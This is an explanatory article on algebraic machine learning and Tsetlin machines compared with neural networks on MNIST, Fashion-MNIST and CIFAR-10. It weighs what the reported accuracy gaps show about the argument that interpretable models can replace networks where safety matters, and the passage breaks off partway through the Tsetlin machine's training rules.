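# Interpretable symbolic learners and neural networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10: what accuracy gaps mean for trust

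## What is compared, and the safety argument built on it

Image classification assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "seven" for a handwritten digit or "frog" for a photograph. Since about 2012 the standard tool has been the neural network, a program that multiplies pixel values by learned numbers called weights, adds up the products, and repeats this over several layers. A smaller line of research builds classifiers out of logical rules, algebraic relations, or the AND, OR and XOR gates of digital circuits. These researchers often test their methods on three public image datasets, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and compare the score with a neural network's. The difference between the two scores, in percentage points, is the accuracy gap. Where the gap is small, some researchers recommend their method over the network because people can supposedly read and check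 what the method has learned.

### The three datasets

Each dataset has ten classes, so a program that picks a class at random is right about 10% of the time.

MNIST, the oldest, holds grey images of handwritten digits, 28 pixels high and 28 wide. They come from two collections of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST had meant to train programs on digits by Census Bureau employees and test them on digits by high-school students, whose writing is harder to read. MNIST's creators, LeCun, Cortes and Burges, object in *The MNIST Database* that results should not depend on which samples are used for training and which for testing. They therefore mixed the two sources, kept the writers of the training and test images separate, scaled every digit to the same size and centred it. They intended the dataset for people who wanted to try a learning method on real data with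 little preparation. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), MNIST was a benchmark for comparing methods from the beginning. The creators prepared 60,000 test images but released only 10,000. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, reconstructed the missing 50,000, partly to find out whether twenty-five years of experiments on one small test set had made it a less reliable test.

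Fashion-MNIST keeps MNIST's format but replaces the digits with fashion products. In *Fashion-MNIST*, Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017) took product photographs from the online shop Zalando, shrank them to 28 by 28 pixels and converted them to greyscale. The classes are T-shirts and tops, trousers, pullovers, dresses, coats, sandals, shirts, sneakers, bags and ankle boots. Zalando's fashion experts supplied the labels, and a second team reviewed them. The dataset was meant to be a harder test that researchers could run with their existing code by changing only the address from which it fetches the data. It contains no white products, because they hardly show against the light background.

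CIFAR-10 consists of small colour photographs of airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. It is named after the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which funded the work. The dataset grew out of a project described in *Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images* (Krizhevsky, 2009), which trained networks to model the statistics of natural images using 80 million tiny pictures from the web. The only label on each picture was the search term that had found it, which was often wrong, so Krizhevsky's group paid students by the hour to remove mislabelled pictures. They kept a picture if it was photo-realistic, had a single prominent object of the class, and would likely prompt the class name as an answer to "What is in this picture?" The object could be partly hidden or seen from an odd angle. *The CIFAR-10 dataset* (Krizhevsky) gives the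 final split, which has exactly 1,000 test images per class.

| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | handwritten digits | clothing, shoes, bags | animals and vehicles |
| Image size | 28 × 28, grey | 28 × 28, grey | 32 × 32, colour |
| Numbers per image | 784 | 784 | 3,072 |
| Training images | 60,000 | 60,000 | 50,000 |
| Test images | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Random guessing | 10% | 10% | 10% |

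The difference in difficulty between MNIST and CIFAR-10 is larger than the table suggests, especially for methods that build rules from single pixels. MNIST digits are centred, so a given pixel carries roughly the same information from one image to the next. For example, the middle of a zero is nearly always blank. In CIFAR-10 photographs of frogs, the same pixel may fall on the frog's eye, its back, or the leaf behind it.

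### Training, testing and the two kinds of network

A learner adjusts itself to fit the images and correct labels of the training set. LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) point out in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* that its performance on those images is of little interest, because the error rate in use is what matters. Researchers estimate that rate on the test set, which the learner has never seen. Test accuracy is the share of test images that the learner classifies correctly. With 10,000 test images, a gap of one percentage point means 100 images.

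Test error usually exceeds training error. LeCun and Bottou's paper gives an approximate law for the difference:

E_test − E_train = k (h / P)^α

Here P is the number of training examples, h is the capacity of the learner (roughly, how complicated a pattern it can represent), α lies between 0.5 and 1, and k is a constant. More data shrinks the difference. More capacity widens it but also lowers the training error, so an intermediate capacity is best. To find it, researchers usually hold back some of the training images as a validation set, which they use to choose settings such as the number of layers or rules and to decide when to stop training. Making those choices on the test set would inflate the test accuracy. None of the three datasets comes with a validation set, so each research group has to create one or explain why its method needs none.

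The neural networks in the comparison are of two main kinds, both built from simple units called neurons. A neuron takes a list of numbers x, multiplies each by a weight, and passes the sum through a fixed function σ, giving the output y = σ(w · x). In the first kind, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), neurons are arranged in layers, and each neuron receives every output of the previous layer. The last layer has one output per class, and the network predicts the class with the largest output. During training, the back-propagation algorithm calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the error, and the program then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Nothing in an MLP's design reflects which pixels are next to each other, so it would learn about as well if the pixels of every image were scrambled in the same way before training.

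A convolutional network (CNN) does have such knowledge. Each neuron in its early layers takes input from only a small patch, say 5 by 5 pixels, and the network applies the same 25 weights at every position in the image. A neuron in the first layer of an MLP needs 784 weights for an MNIST digit, and what it learns about a stroke in one corner doesn't help it recognize the same stroke in another corner. LeCun and colleagues describe the local connections and the constraints on the weights as a way to build prior knowledge about two-dimensional shapes into the design. This makes a CNN harder to match than an MLP on photographs, so an accuracy gap is hard to interpret without knowing which kind of network was the baseline (the method used for comparison).

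### What makes a learner symbolic

Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues (2025), in *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors*, adopt three conditions for calling a representation symbolic: it has a set of symbols, grammatical rules allow the symbols to combine in possibly endless ways, and each symbol and permitted combination can have a meaning in the domain at hand. Numbers are symbols too, but the arrays of numbers inside a neural network typically fail the last two conditions, because their size is fixed when the network is designed and a single entry means almost nothing apart from its neighbours.

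In a rule such as "if the centre pixel is light and the pixel six rows above it is dark, vote for zero", every part refers to something, and so does the whole. *Decision Tree Learning with Spatial Modal Logics* (2021) distinguishes the two kinds of learner by what training produces. Training a neural network produces an algebraic function, whereas training a symbolic learner produces a structure of logical formulas that anyone can translate directly into ordinary language. Pixels are numbers from 0 to 255, but a comparison with a threshold ("this pixel is darker than 128") is either true or false, so a rule can use it. Converting pixel values into true-or-false inputs in this way is called Booleanisation.

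Here, a symbolic learner is a method that learns from data a model made of discrete parts with a logical or algebraic meaning, such as rules, relations or logic gates. A model is interpretable if a person can follow its own working parts, without a separate explanation made afterwards. Ciatto and colleagues count a language as symbolic only if people as well as computers can understand it, which would make every symbolic model understandable by definition. Defining "symbolic" by form alone is more useful because it lets us test whether a symbolic model with thousands of parts is still interpretable.

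The last clause of that definition excludes a large and popular family of methods that try to explain a neural network after it has been trained. Some of these methods produce rules. Ciatto and colleagues reviewed 132 methods for extracting symbolic knowledge from trained predictors. The extracted rules can look just like a symbolic learner's model, but they only describe the network, which still makes the decisions.

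Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that such descriptions are bound to be wrong somewhere. If an explanation matched the network everywhere, nobody would need the network, and if it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%. An explanation can also give the same answers as the model it describes, but for different reasons. Rudin's example is a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data, so a second model could reproduce many of the predictions from race and "explain" them by a factor that the first model never uses. Image classifiers are commonly explained with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affected the answer. Rudin shows a picture of a dog for which the map for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute".

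A symbolic learner avoids this problem because its rules determine its output. Extracted rules would avoid it too if someone replaced the network with them, but then the relevant accuracy is that of the rules.

### The substitution argument

Getting from a small accuracy gap to a recommendation takes several steps, which researchers seldom write out in full. Set down as premises, the substitution argument runs like this:

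1. If people can read a model's workings, they can check it for faults that test accuracy misses.
2. Symbolic learners produce such models.
3. Symbolic learners are accurate enough to take a neural network's place.
4. What holds on these image datasets holds for the tasks where safety matters.

The conclusion is that people should use a symbolic learner instead of a neural network where safety matters.

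Rudin's discussion of COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, illustrates premise 1 well. The score leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, which judges are supposed to consider themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. They could see the omission at once in a transparent model, but not from any accuracy figure. However, COMPAS works from a questionnaire, where each input already has a name, and Rudin grants that interpretability is much harder to define for computer vision.

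Premises 2 and 3 must be true of the same trained model. If an algorithm produces a short list of rules that anyone can read and a separate, huge list that nearly matches a CNN's accuracy, the two results together still do not support the conclusion. What counts as "accurate enough" also depends on how much harm an error would do and how valuable the checking is.

*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) gives a reason to be careful with premise 4. It says that machine learning developed essentially for low-stakes decisions, such as handwriting recognition, whereas in a high-stakes decision even one false positive or false negative could be too many. The article uses this contrast to argue for interpretable models. But if low-stakes tasks are a poor guide to high-stakes ones, a good score on handwritten digits is also weak evidence that a symbolic learner is ready for use in a hospital.

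Two examples show how researchers make this kind of argument. The first is ALMA, an EU-funded project on algebraic machine learning, a method that encodes a task as algebraic statements and computes a model from them. The project ran from September 2020 to February 2025, according to UC3M's *ALMA*, the project record at Carlos III University in Madrid, one of the partners. The other partners included the Champalimaud Foundation in Lisbon, the company Algebraic AI and the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. FETFX's *ALMA*, the launch notice, introduces the method as an alternative to "traditional statistical methods such as neural networks".

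The official objectives, listed on the European Commission's research portal CORDIS, are to reduce bias and prevent discrimination, to promote trust and reliability, to build complex ethical constraints into AI systems, and to let many local learners cooperate without pooling private data. Much of this depends on premise 2. The model consists of discrete sets and graphs, which the objectives describe as "a good starting point" for descriptions that people can understand. In CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, which covers March 2022 to August 2023, the partners strengthened this to "ideal". They also credited the method with "higher mathematical transparency than deep networks" and greater human control than "black boxes" allow, and named healthcare as an area where it could do much good. They were more cautious about ethics, saying that the method "may offer" a way to keep machine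 intelligence in line with the principles of its operators.

ALMA's partners also wanted people to be able to impose hard constraints during learning, so that a model would obey a rule from the start. This is separate from the substitution argument, and it could give people a reason to trust a model even if nobody could read the finished version.

Premise 3 appears in the main scientific paper on the method. In *Algebraic Machine Learning*, Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman and colleagues (2025) report performance comparable to optimised multilayer perceptrons on all three datasets and on medical images, and add that their method needs no validation data. They too call their algebraic approach transparent, because they say it makes it easier to analyse how learning works. But Premise 2 requires that a person can read the particular model the method produces, and someone who understands the mathematics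 of the method may still be unable to do that.

The other example is the convolutional Tsetlin machine, which classifies images by letting a large number of logical rules vote. In *The Convolutional Tsetlin Machine*, Granmo, Glimsdal and colleagues (2019) introduce it as "an interpretable alternative to CNNs". They argue in the opening pages that CNNs are complex and hard to interpret, while rules in propositional logic are easy to interpret, which is "crucial for high stakes decisions". They add that earlier Tsetlin machines struggled to match the accuracy of CNNs, and the new design is meant to close that gap. They test it on handwritten digits, old Japanese characters, the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST and an artificial logic puzzle. None of these tests involves a high-stakes decision, so applying the results to such decisions depends on premise 4, which they don't argue for in the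 opening pages.

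## Algebraic machine learning against multilayer perceptrons

Martin-Maroto and colleagues introduced algebraic machine learning, the method behind the ALMA project, in 2018. It uses statements about which symbols are contained in which others. With 50,000 training images, its accuracy is within one percentage point of the best multilayer perceptron's on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, but only when an ordinary numerical classifier is added as the last step. Without that step, the gap ranges from 0.8 points on MNIST to 6 points on CIFAR-10.

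### Turning images into statements

The basic symbols are called constants. For black-and-white images, each pixel position has two constants, one for black and one for white, and each class has one. MNIST therefore needs 2 × 784 = 1,568 pixel constants and ten class constants.

An operation written ⊙ merges constants into terms. An image is the term that merges the 784 constants for the colours its pixels actually have. The operation obeys three laws:

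- a ⊙ b = b ⊙ a
- (a ⊙ b) ⊙ c = a ⊙ (b ⊙ c)
- a ⊙ a = a

The last law, idempotence, means that merging something with itself changes nothing. Under these laws a term behaves like a set, in which order and repetition don't matter. A structure with such an operation is called a semilattice.

The operation also defines a containment relation. T_L is contained in T_R, written T_L ≤ T_R, if and only if merging T_L into T_R leaves T_R unchanged (T_R ⊙ T_L = T_R). For a training image of a seven, "seven ≤ image" is a positive training statement and "three ≰ image" is a negative one. Each image has one right class and nine wrong ones, so 50,000 MNIST images give 50,000 positive statements and 450,000 negative ones.

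Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 need more than two brightness levels, so Martin-Maroto and colleagues reduced their pixel values to 20 levels and gave each level two constants, l and g. Extra statements order the constants so that l(s) ≤ l(s+1) and g(s+1) ≤ g(s). A pixel at level 12 therefore contains the l constants for every level up to 12 and the g constants for every level from 12 upwards. In effect, l means "at least this bright" and g means "at most this bright", so the encoding is a form of Booleanisation with many thresholds. CIFAR-10 takes 3,072 × 40 = 122,880 such constants. None of them encodes which pixels are neighbours, so the method has as little built-in knowledge of images as an MLP.

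### Atoms and the subset test

A model is a concrete structure in which the statements are true or false. Here it is a list of atoms, each of which is a set of constants, such as {c2, c5}. *Finite Atomized Semilattices* (2021), by Martin-Maroto and de Polavieja, develops the mathematics of these structures but does not discuss machine learning.

An atom belongs to a term if the two have at least one constant in common. If A(T) stands for all the atoms that belong to T, then:

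A(c1 ⊙ c2 ⊙ … ⊙ cn) = A(c1) ∪ A(c2) ∪ … ∪ A(cn)

T_L ≤ T_R exactly when A(T_L) ⊆ A(T_R)

The second line is the subset test. The program determines whether an image is a seven by checking that every atom of the constant "seven" also belongs to the image.

For example, suppose the model has the atom {seven, black at pixel 40, white at pixel 90}. This atom belongs to "seven", so it must also belong to any image that passes the test. It belongs to an image only if pixel 40 is black or pixel 90 is white. Each atom of a class therefore requires an image to have at least one of the pixel values it lists, and an image strictly belongs to the class if it meets all of these requirements.

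### Making a statement true

Training starts with one atom per constant. In this initial model, nothing is contained in anything else except in trivial cases, such as a pixel constant in an image that has that pixel. A procedure called Full Crossing then makes the positive training statements true one at a time.

To enforce T_L ≤ T_R, the program collects D, the atoms that make the statement false because they belong to T_L but not to T_R. It also collects R, all the atoms of T_R. It then replaces each atom in D with the unions of that atom and each atom in R. Each union shares a constant with T_R, so the subset test now succeeds.

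Martin-Maroto and colleagues give a small example with five atoms: {c1, c2, c3}, {c2, c5}, {c1, c6}, {c3} and {c3, c4}. The statement to enforce is c1 ⊙ c2 ≤ c3 ⊙ c4. The atoms with c1 or c2 are {c1, c2, c3}, {c2, c5} and {c1, c6}, and the last two contain neither c3 nor c4. The program has to replace those two, and it combines each of them with the three atoms of the right-hand side:

| To replace | with {c1, c2, c3} | with {c3} | with {c3, c4} |
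|---|---|---|---|
| {c2, c5} | {c1, c2, c3, c5} | {c2, c3, c5} | {c2, c3, c4, c5} |
| {c1, c6} | {c1, c2, c3, c6} | {c1, c3, c6} | {c1, c3, c4, c6} |

Some of these atoms are redundant because they are unions of other atoms in the model, so deleting them doesn't change the truth of any statement. For instance, {c2, c3, c4, c5} is the union of {c2, c3, c5} and {c3, c4}. The researchers delete the two atoms in the last column. By their definition, the two in the first column can also be deleted, because {c1, c2, c3} remains in the model and supplies the extra constant. Five atoms are left: {c1, c2, c3}, {c3}, {c3, c4}, {c2, c3, c5} and {c1, c3, c6}. Every atom that has c1 or c2 now also has c3, so the statement holds.

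Martin-Maroto and colleagues prove that each crossing in Full Crossing adds only the new statement and whatever follows logically from it and the earlier ones, and that the order of the crossings doesn't matter. In the resulting model, called the freest model, only the training statements and their logical consequences are true.

The freest model is a poor classifier on its own because it rejects any new image whose class doesn't follow logically from the training images. The method generalises by keeping only some of the atoms. Deleting an atom removes a requirement, so the model accepts more images.

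### A hidden rule in 4 by 4 images

A toy problem with black-and-white images of 4 by 4 pixels shows which atoms are worth keeping. In every example, the first column is entirely black and each of the other three columns has at least one white pixel. A column of four pixels has 15 possible patterns with at least one white pixel, so 15³ = 3,375 images fit the rule. The program receives all of them as examples of a property p but doesn't receive the rule.

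As the program crossed the 3,375 statements, the number of non-redundant atoms rose to about 6,000 and then fell to 51. These are the final atoms:

| Number of atoms | Constants in each atom | Requirement for property p |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | one pixel constant | none, since p is absent |
| 4 | p, and black at one pixel of the first column | this pixel is black |
| 12 | p, and both black and white at one pixel of another column | this pixel is black or white |
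| 3 | p, and white at all four pixels of another column | at least one of the four is white |

The twelve atoms that pair black with white exclude nothing, since every pixel is one or the other. The four atoms for the first column and the three for the other columns together express the hidden rule.

All 51 atoms were already present after 200 crossings, when the program had used about 6% of the examples, but they were mixed with larger atoms that later examples would eliminate. To pick out the useful atoms at that stage, the researchers use counterexamples, which are images that break the rule, and keep the atoms that reject them. This selects the seven atoms that express the rule, and these seven classify the images without error.

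Martin-Maroto and colleagues prove more generally that, with enough examples, the atoms useful for classification are the same as those of the underlying rule. The theorem covers only rules that containment statements can express. Handwritten digits may not have such a rule, and the 2018 paper describes them as lacking any formal or simple description. The toy problem shows how the method can find a pattern, but evidence that it does so on real images has to come from test accuracy.

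### Why the method needs Sparse Crossing

Full Crossing is impractical for images of realistic size because the number of atoms grows too quickly. For n × n images, the freest model of the rule "the image has at least one completely black column" has 2n² + nⁿ non-redundant atoms, including one for every way of choosing a pixel from each column. That is 288 atoms for 4 × 4 images and more than 10⁴⁰ for images of MNIST's size.

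Sparse Crossing computes a small part of the freest model directly. It forms unions as in the table above but keeps only the atoms it needs for the negative training statements, which are three of the six in the small example. Dropping atoms can't make a positive statement false, because the subset test then has fewer atoms to check. A negative statement needs only one atom that belongs to the left side and not to the right, so a model never needs more atoms than there are negative statements.

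Deciding which atoms to drop is difficult because an atom that seems unnecessary now may later, after more crossings, prove to be the only one that could have prevented an image from being assigned to a wrong class. The algorithm therefore tracks a quantity called the trace and keeps enough atoms to preserve it, which guarantees that the negative statements will still hold after all the crossings.

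For image datasets, the program trains on batches that grow from 500 images to two-thirds of the training set. After each batch, it adds the new atoms to the existing ones and deletes any old atoms that the latest positive examples contradict. Training stops when the combined model makes no errors on the training set. The program then keeps a tenth of the atoms, favouring those that reject different counterexamples. The algorithm makes random choices, so separate runs produce different models, and researchers can pool the atoms from these models into a larger one.

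Repeated training did not lead to overfitting on MNIST. In one long run, the error on the training images reached zero after about 100 batches, and test error kept falling for hundreds more, to about 2.5%. Test error hardly depended on model size once the model had more than 30,000 atoms. This supports the researchers' claim that they need no validation data to decide when to stop training.

### Strict logic leaves many images without a class

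The strict subset test assigned a class to only about 70% of the MNIST test images after training on 50,000 images. Each remaining image failed at least one requirement for every digit.

A rough calculation explains why. An atom of the class "seven" grows each time a training seven contradicts it, and it can grow only a limited number of times. If an atom has been consistent with h positive examples in a row since it last grew, its expected chance of wrongly rejecting the next one is about 1/(h + 2). For a model with Z atoms, the two kinds of error behave differently:

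P(wrongly rejecting the right class) ≈ 1/h₁ + 1/h₂ + … + 1/h_Z

P(wrongly accepting another class) ≈ q₁ × q₂ × … × q_Z

Here qᵢ is the chance that atom i fails to exclude a wrong class, and the formula treats the atoms as independent. More atoms make false acceptances much rarer, but each one adds a small risk of a false rejection. Martin-Maroto and colleagues estimate that risk at 0.0002 for a typical MNIST atom. Their estimate counts images of all ten digits, but an atom for "seven" can wrongly reject only sevens, about a tenth of the images, so the risk for a given seven is closer to 0.002. With more than a thousand atoms per digit, some false rejections are likely.

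The researchers get around this by counting what they call misses, which are atoms that belong to the class constant but not to the image. When the program checked test images against "seven", sevens had 11 misses on average and other digits had 1,192. Choosing the class with the fewest misses gives every image an answer, but an answer of "seven" now means that "seven" fits better than the other nine classes, not that the program has deduced that the image is a seven.

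### Results with full training sets

The 2018 version of the method only separated one digit from the other nine. Martin-Maroto and colleagues reported an average error of 4.08% with a single model, 1.07% when ten models voted, and 0.78% when each digit had its own permitted number of misses. These results are weaker than they appear, because a program that always answered "no" would be wrong only about 10% of the time, and the researchers chose these limits to minimise error on the test images.

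In the 2025 paper, Martin-Maroto and colleagues trained one algebraic model on all ten classes of each dataset, without validation data, and compared it with 360 MLPs. The MLPs had two to four hidden layers and varied in layer width, learning rate and the penalty on large weights. The researchers used a validation set to decide when to stop training each MLP and to choose the best of the 360.

| Training images | Algebraic, fewest misses | Algebraic, with readout | Best MLP | Average MLP |
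|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 50,000 | 97.63% | 98.43% | 98.46% | 98.03% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 50,000 | 87.27% | 89.47% | 89.52% | 88.40% |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 | 48.56% | 53.60% | 54.58% | 54.12% |
| MNIST, 1,000 | 90.24% | 91.56% | 88.70% | 87.73% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 1,000 | 79.62% | 81.89% | 80.73% | 79.52% |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 | 36.33% | 38.49% | 36.23% | 35.58% |

With the readout and 50,000 training images, the algebraic model made three more errors than the best MLP on MNIST's 10,000 test images and five more on Fashion-MNIST's. Differences this small could be due to chance. On CIFAR-10 the gap was 0.98 percentage points, and both methods misclassified almost half the photographs, which reflects how weak a baseline an MLP is for this dataset.

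The algebraic method could have used all 60,000 MNIST training images, but the researchers gave it the same 50,000 as the MLPs, which made the comparison fair to the MLPs in that respect.

The researchers chose Sparse Crossing's four settings by hand, from experience with synthetic data and MNIST, so the claim that the method needs no tuning must be qualified. They left the settings unchanged for the other image datasets, which makes Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 better tests of the claim than MNIST. The method did well on Fashion-MNIST.

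### What the readout adds

The readout is a logistic regression, a standard statistical classifier. For each image, it receives +1 for every atom that belongs to the image and −1 for every atom that doesn't. It then calculates a score for each class k:

score_k = w_k1 x_1 + w_k2 x_2 + … + w_kZ x_Z

The values x are the +1s and −1s, and the program learns the weights w by gradually reducing the error on the training set. It predicts the class with the highest score. Each score is the same kind of weighted sum as in the last layer of an MLP. Unlike counting misses, which treats every atom of a class alike, the readout can give atoms different weights and let atoms from one class affect the score of another.

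The readout helped more on harder datasets. With 50,000 training images, it added 0.80 points on MNIST, 2.20 on Fashion-MNIST and 5.04 on CIFAR-10. Without it, the algebraic model did worse than the average MLP on all three. The result that supports premise 3 of the substitution argument therefore comes from a hybrid that uses learned weights to classify images from algebraic features. Anyone checking the hybrid would have to follow the weights as well as the atoms, and whether people can read the atoms on real images is a separate problem.

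Martin-Maroto and colleagues take a more favourable view. They suggest that image data separate into an algebraic part and a statistical part, and report that accuracy did not improve when they replaced the readout with a multi-layer network. The lack of improvement suggests that the atoms already capture most of the nonlinear structure needed for classification. A useful control would be to train the same readout on random sets of pixel constants, since a weighted sum of thousands of random features can also classify images fairly well.

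The readout may also limit people's ability to impose rules on a model during training. Every positive statement remains true in the algebraic model, but the readout may still choose a class whose requirements the image fails. Even without a readout, a statement may not capture what its author intended. The researchers used the method to find Hamiltonian cycles, closed routes that visit every node of a graph exactly once, from only a description of the graph and the goal. It found them in some graphs known to be difficult, though more slowly than the best specialised algorithms. The researchers call the constraints in that encoding "more an invitation than a hard constraint", because some models satisfy every statement without containing a Hamiltonian cycle.

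### The 2026 study of small datasets

With only 1,000 training images, the algebraic model with the readout beat the best MLP on all three datasets, by 1.2 to 2.9 points. *Algebraic Machine Learning for Small-to-Medium Datasets Is Competitive against Strong Standard Baselines* (Méndez, Martin-Maroto and de Polavieja, 2026) followed this up in May with a broader comparison on twelve image datasets, including handwriting, medical images and photographs of objects, with 50 to 2,000 training examples.

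The baselines were MLPs, CNNs, support vector machines (SVMs), random forests, XGBoost and LightGBM. An SVM places the boundary between classes as far as possible from the nearest examples, and the last three methods combine many decision trees. For each baseline, the researchers tried 200 random settings and chose among them by five-fold cross-validation. They split the training images into five parts, trained on four and scored on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had been used once for scoring. They then retrained the baseline on all the training images with the best settings. The algebraic method ran once, with fixed settings and the readout.

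Because some classes were much rarer than others, the main measure was macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1. For one class, F1 = 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of images assigned to the class that belong to it, and R is the share of the class's images that the program assigns to it. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores over all classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

Across all datasets and sample sizes, the algebraic method led every baseline by a statistically significant margin. Its typical lead ranged from 0.0157 over random forests to 0.0334 over LightGBM, and was 0.0269 over MLPs and 0.0279 over CNNs. It did best with 200 to 1,000 examples, where it came first at least twice as often as any other method. The CNNs caught up at 2,000 examples, where the estimated difference fell to 0.0031 (95% confidence interval −0.0759 to +0.0612).

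The aggregate result is less secure because it counts the same dataset up to six times, once for each training size. Méndez and colleagues acknowledge that this may make their statistical tests too optimistic. When they analysed each size separately, only 5 of the 36 comparisons with baselines were significant, and none of those 5 involved a CNN.

The accuracies on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 are also more mixed than the aggregate:

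| Training images | Algebraic, with readout | MLP | CNN | SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 200 | 75.75% | 77.27% | 78.86% | 77.59% |
| MNIST, 1,000 | 90.74% | 89.34% | 90.57% | 91.30% |
| MNIST, 2,000 | 92.99% | 89.40% | 93.75% | 93.72% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 200 | 74.74% | 75.07% | 67.58% | 75.58% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 1,000 | 81.74% | 76.63% | 79.67% | 81.25% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 2,000 | 83.78% | 81.58% | 83.08% | 82.85% |
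| CIFAR-10, 200 | 27.61% | 25.33% | 25.35% | 26.32% |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 | 38.01% | 31.87% | 39.12% | 36.46% |
| CIFAR-10, 2,000 | 42.58% | 36.08% | 44.29% | 40.53% |

At every size on MNIST, at least one baseline was more accurate than the algebraic method. The algebraic method was the most accurate on Fashion-MNIST with 1,000 and 2,000 images, and on CIFAR-10 with 200 and 500.

The neural networks also seem to have trained too briefly. Each made at most 50 passes through the training images in batches of 128, so with 1,000 images it adjusted its weights no more than 400 times, in small steps. On a dataset of house numbers, the CNN with 1,000 training images scored 19.46% and a macro-F1 of 0.033, about the same as labeling every image with the same digit. With 2,000 images it scored 75.03%, against 43.70% for the algebraic method. This jump suggests that the CNN had barely begun to learn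 in the smaller run. On Fashion-MNIST with 1,000 images, the MLP was about four points less accurate than the best one in the 2025 paper, which was chosen using a large validation set. This widened the algebraic method's lead from 1.2 points to 5.1.

A weak baseline also inflates one of the 2025 paper's medical results. On DermaMNIST, a set of skin-lesion images, the algebraic model with the readout scored 74.21% and the best MLP 65.94%. In the 2026 study, an SVM scored 66.88% on the same test set, apparently by giving every image the most common diagnosis. The MLP did worse than that, so the algebraic model's eight-point lead over it is little evidence of how the method compares with a competent neural network.

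Méndez and colleagues also measured the readout's contribution. The readout improved macro-F1 on every image dataset at every size, typically by 0.0368, which is more than the method's lead over any baseline. With fewest misses instead of the readout, the algebraic method's average rank among the seven methods would have been 4.79, about level with LightGBM. They conclude that the atoms contain useful information of their own, and say that more controlled experiments are needed to separate the atoms' contribution from the readout's. On 29 tabular datasets, the readout added only 0.0056, but XGBoost beat the algebraic method overall on those datasets.

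The fixed settings remain a practical advantage, since someone with 200 labelled images can use them all for training. But the slowest algebraic runs, on image datasets with 2,000 examples, took about a week each, while the baselines, on different hardware, needed at most about a day for each dataset and size. Méndez and colleagues attribute the slowness to software that makes little use of parallel processing, and regard it as an engineering problem. For now, it restricts the method to small images. Apart from one set of 128 by 128 object photographs, the 2026 study used nothing larger than 32 by 32 pixels, because larger images would have taken too much time and memory on the researchers' desktop computers. The largest medical images in either study were 64 by 64.

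## Tsetlin machines: rules that vote, learned by reward and penalty

A Tsetlin machine classifies an image by counting how many of its learned rules match it. *The Tsetlin Machine* (Granmo, 2018) introduced the method, which is named after M. L. Tsetlin, who developed its basic learning unit in the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the convolutional version's accuracy is within one percentage point of an 18-layer CNN's. On CIFAR-10, single machines classify roughly 60 to 75% of the test images correctly, and the best combination of machines reaches 82.8%. That is far better than an MLP but more than 16 points below the strongest neural networks.

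### Literals, clauses and votes

The machine accepts only true-or-false inputs, so images must go through Booleanisation first. On MNIST, a single threshold turns each pixel into one input, such as "pixel 40 is bright". A literal is an input or its negation ("pixel 40 is not bright"), so 784 pixels give 1,568 literals. A clause joins some of these literals with AND, and it fires when all of them are true. For example:

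pixel 40 is bright AND pixel 41 is bright AND pixel 90 is not bright

Each class has its own clauses. Half are positive and vote for the class when they fire, and the other half are negative and vote against it. The vote sum v is the number of positive clauses that fire minus the number of negative clauses that fire. The program calculates v for every class and predicts the class with the highest v.

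Unlike the strict subset test of algebraic machine learning, this vote assigns every image a class, because an image needs to match only some of a class's clauses. If a clause wrongly fails to fire, the class loses one vote.

### The counter behind each literal

To learn which literals belong in which clause, the machine keeps a separate counter, called a Tsetlin automaton, for every literal in every clause. The counter runs from 1 to 2N, and the clause includes the literal only when the counter is above N.

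With N = 3, for instance, a counter at 4 only just includes its literal. A reward strengthens that choice by moving the counter to 5, while a penalty moves it to 3 and removes the literal from the clause. If the counter were at 6, it would take three penalties in a row to remove the literal, so a few misleading examples rarely change a well-established rule.

The finished model consists of rules, but training adjusts numerical counters. A machine with 2,000 clauses for each of the ten digits has about 31 million of them (2,000 × 10 × 1,568).

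### Two kinds of feedback

Training goes through the images one at a time. For each image, the program updates some clauses of the correct class and some clauses of a randomly chosen wrong class. Positive clauses of the correct class receive Type I feedback, which makes them fire more often on similar images. Positive clauses of the wrong class receive Type II feedback, which stops them from firing on this image. Negative clauses receive Type II feedback in the correct class and Type I feedback in the wrong class.

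| Feedback | Counters of literals that are true for the image | Counters of literals that are false for the image |
|---|---|---|
| Type I, clause fires | towards inclusion, with probability (s − 1)/s | towards exclusion, with probability 1/s |
| Type I, clause does not fire | towards exclusion, with probability 1/s | towards exclusion, with probability 1/s |
| Type II, clause fires | no change | towards inclusion |
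| Type II, clause does not fire | no change | no change |

Type II feedback works because a single false literal keeps a clause from firing. The feedback stops automatically once the clause includes one.

The parameter s, which the user sets, controls how specific the clauses become. Suppose that a clause containing a certain literal would match a share p of the images that bring it Type I feedback. Matching images push the literal's counter towards inclusion and the others push it towards exclusion. Inclusion wins if

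p × (s − 1)/s > (1 − p) × 1/s

which simplifies to p > 1/s. With s = 10, a clause therefore tends to gain literals until it matches only about a tenth of those images. A larger s gives longer and more specific rules.

The other parameter, T, is a target for the vote sum. The program gives feedback to a clause of the correct class with probability

(T − clip(v, −T, T)) / 2T

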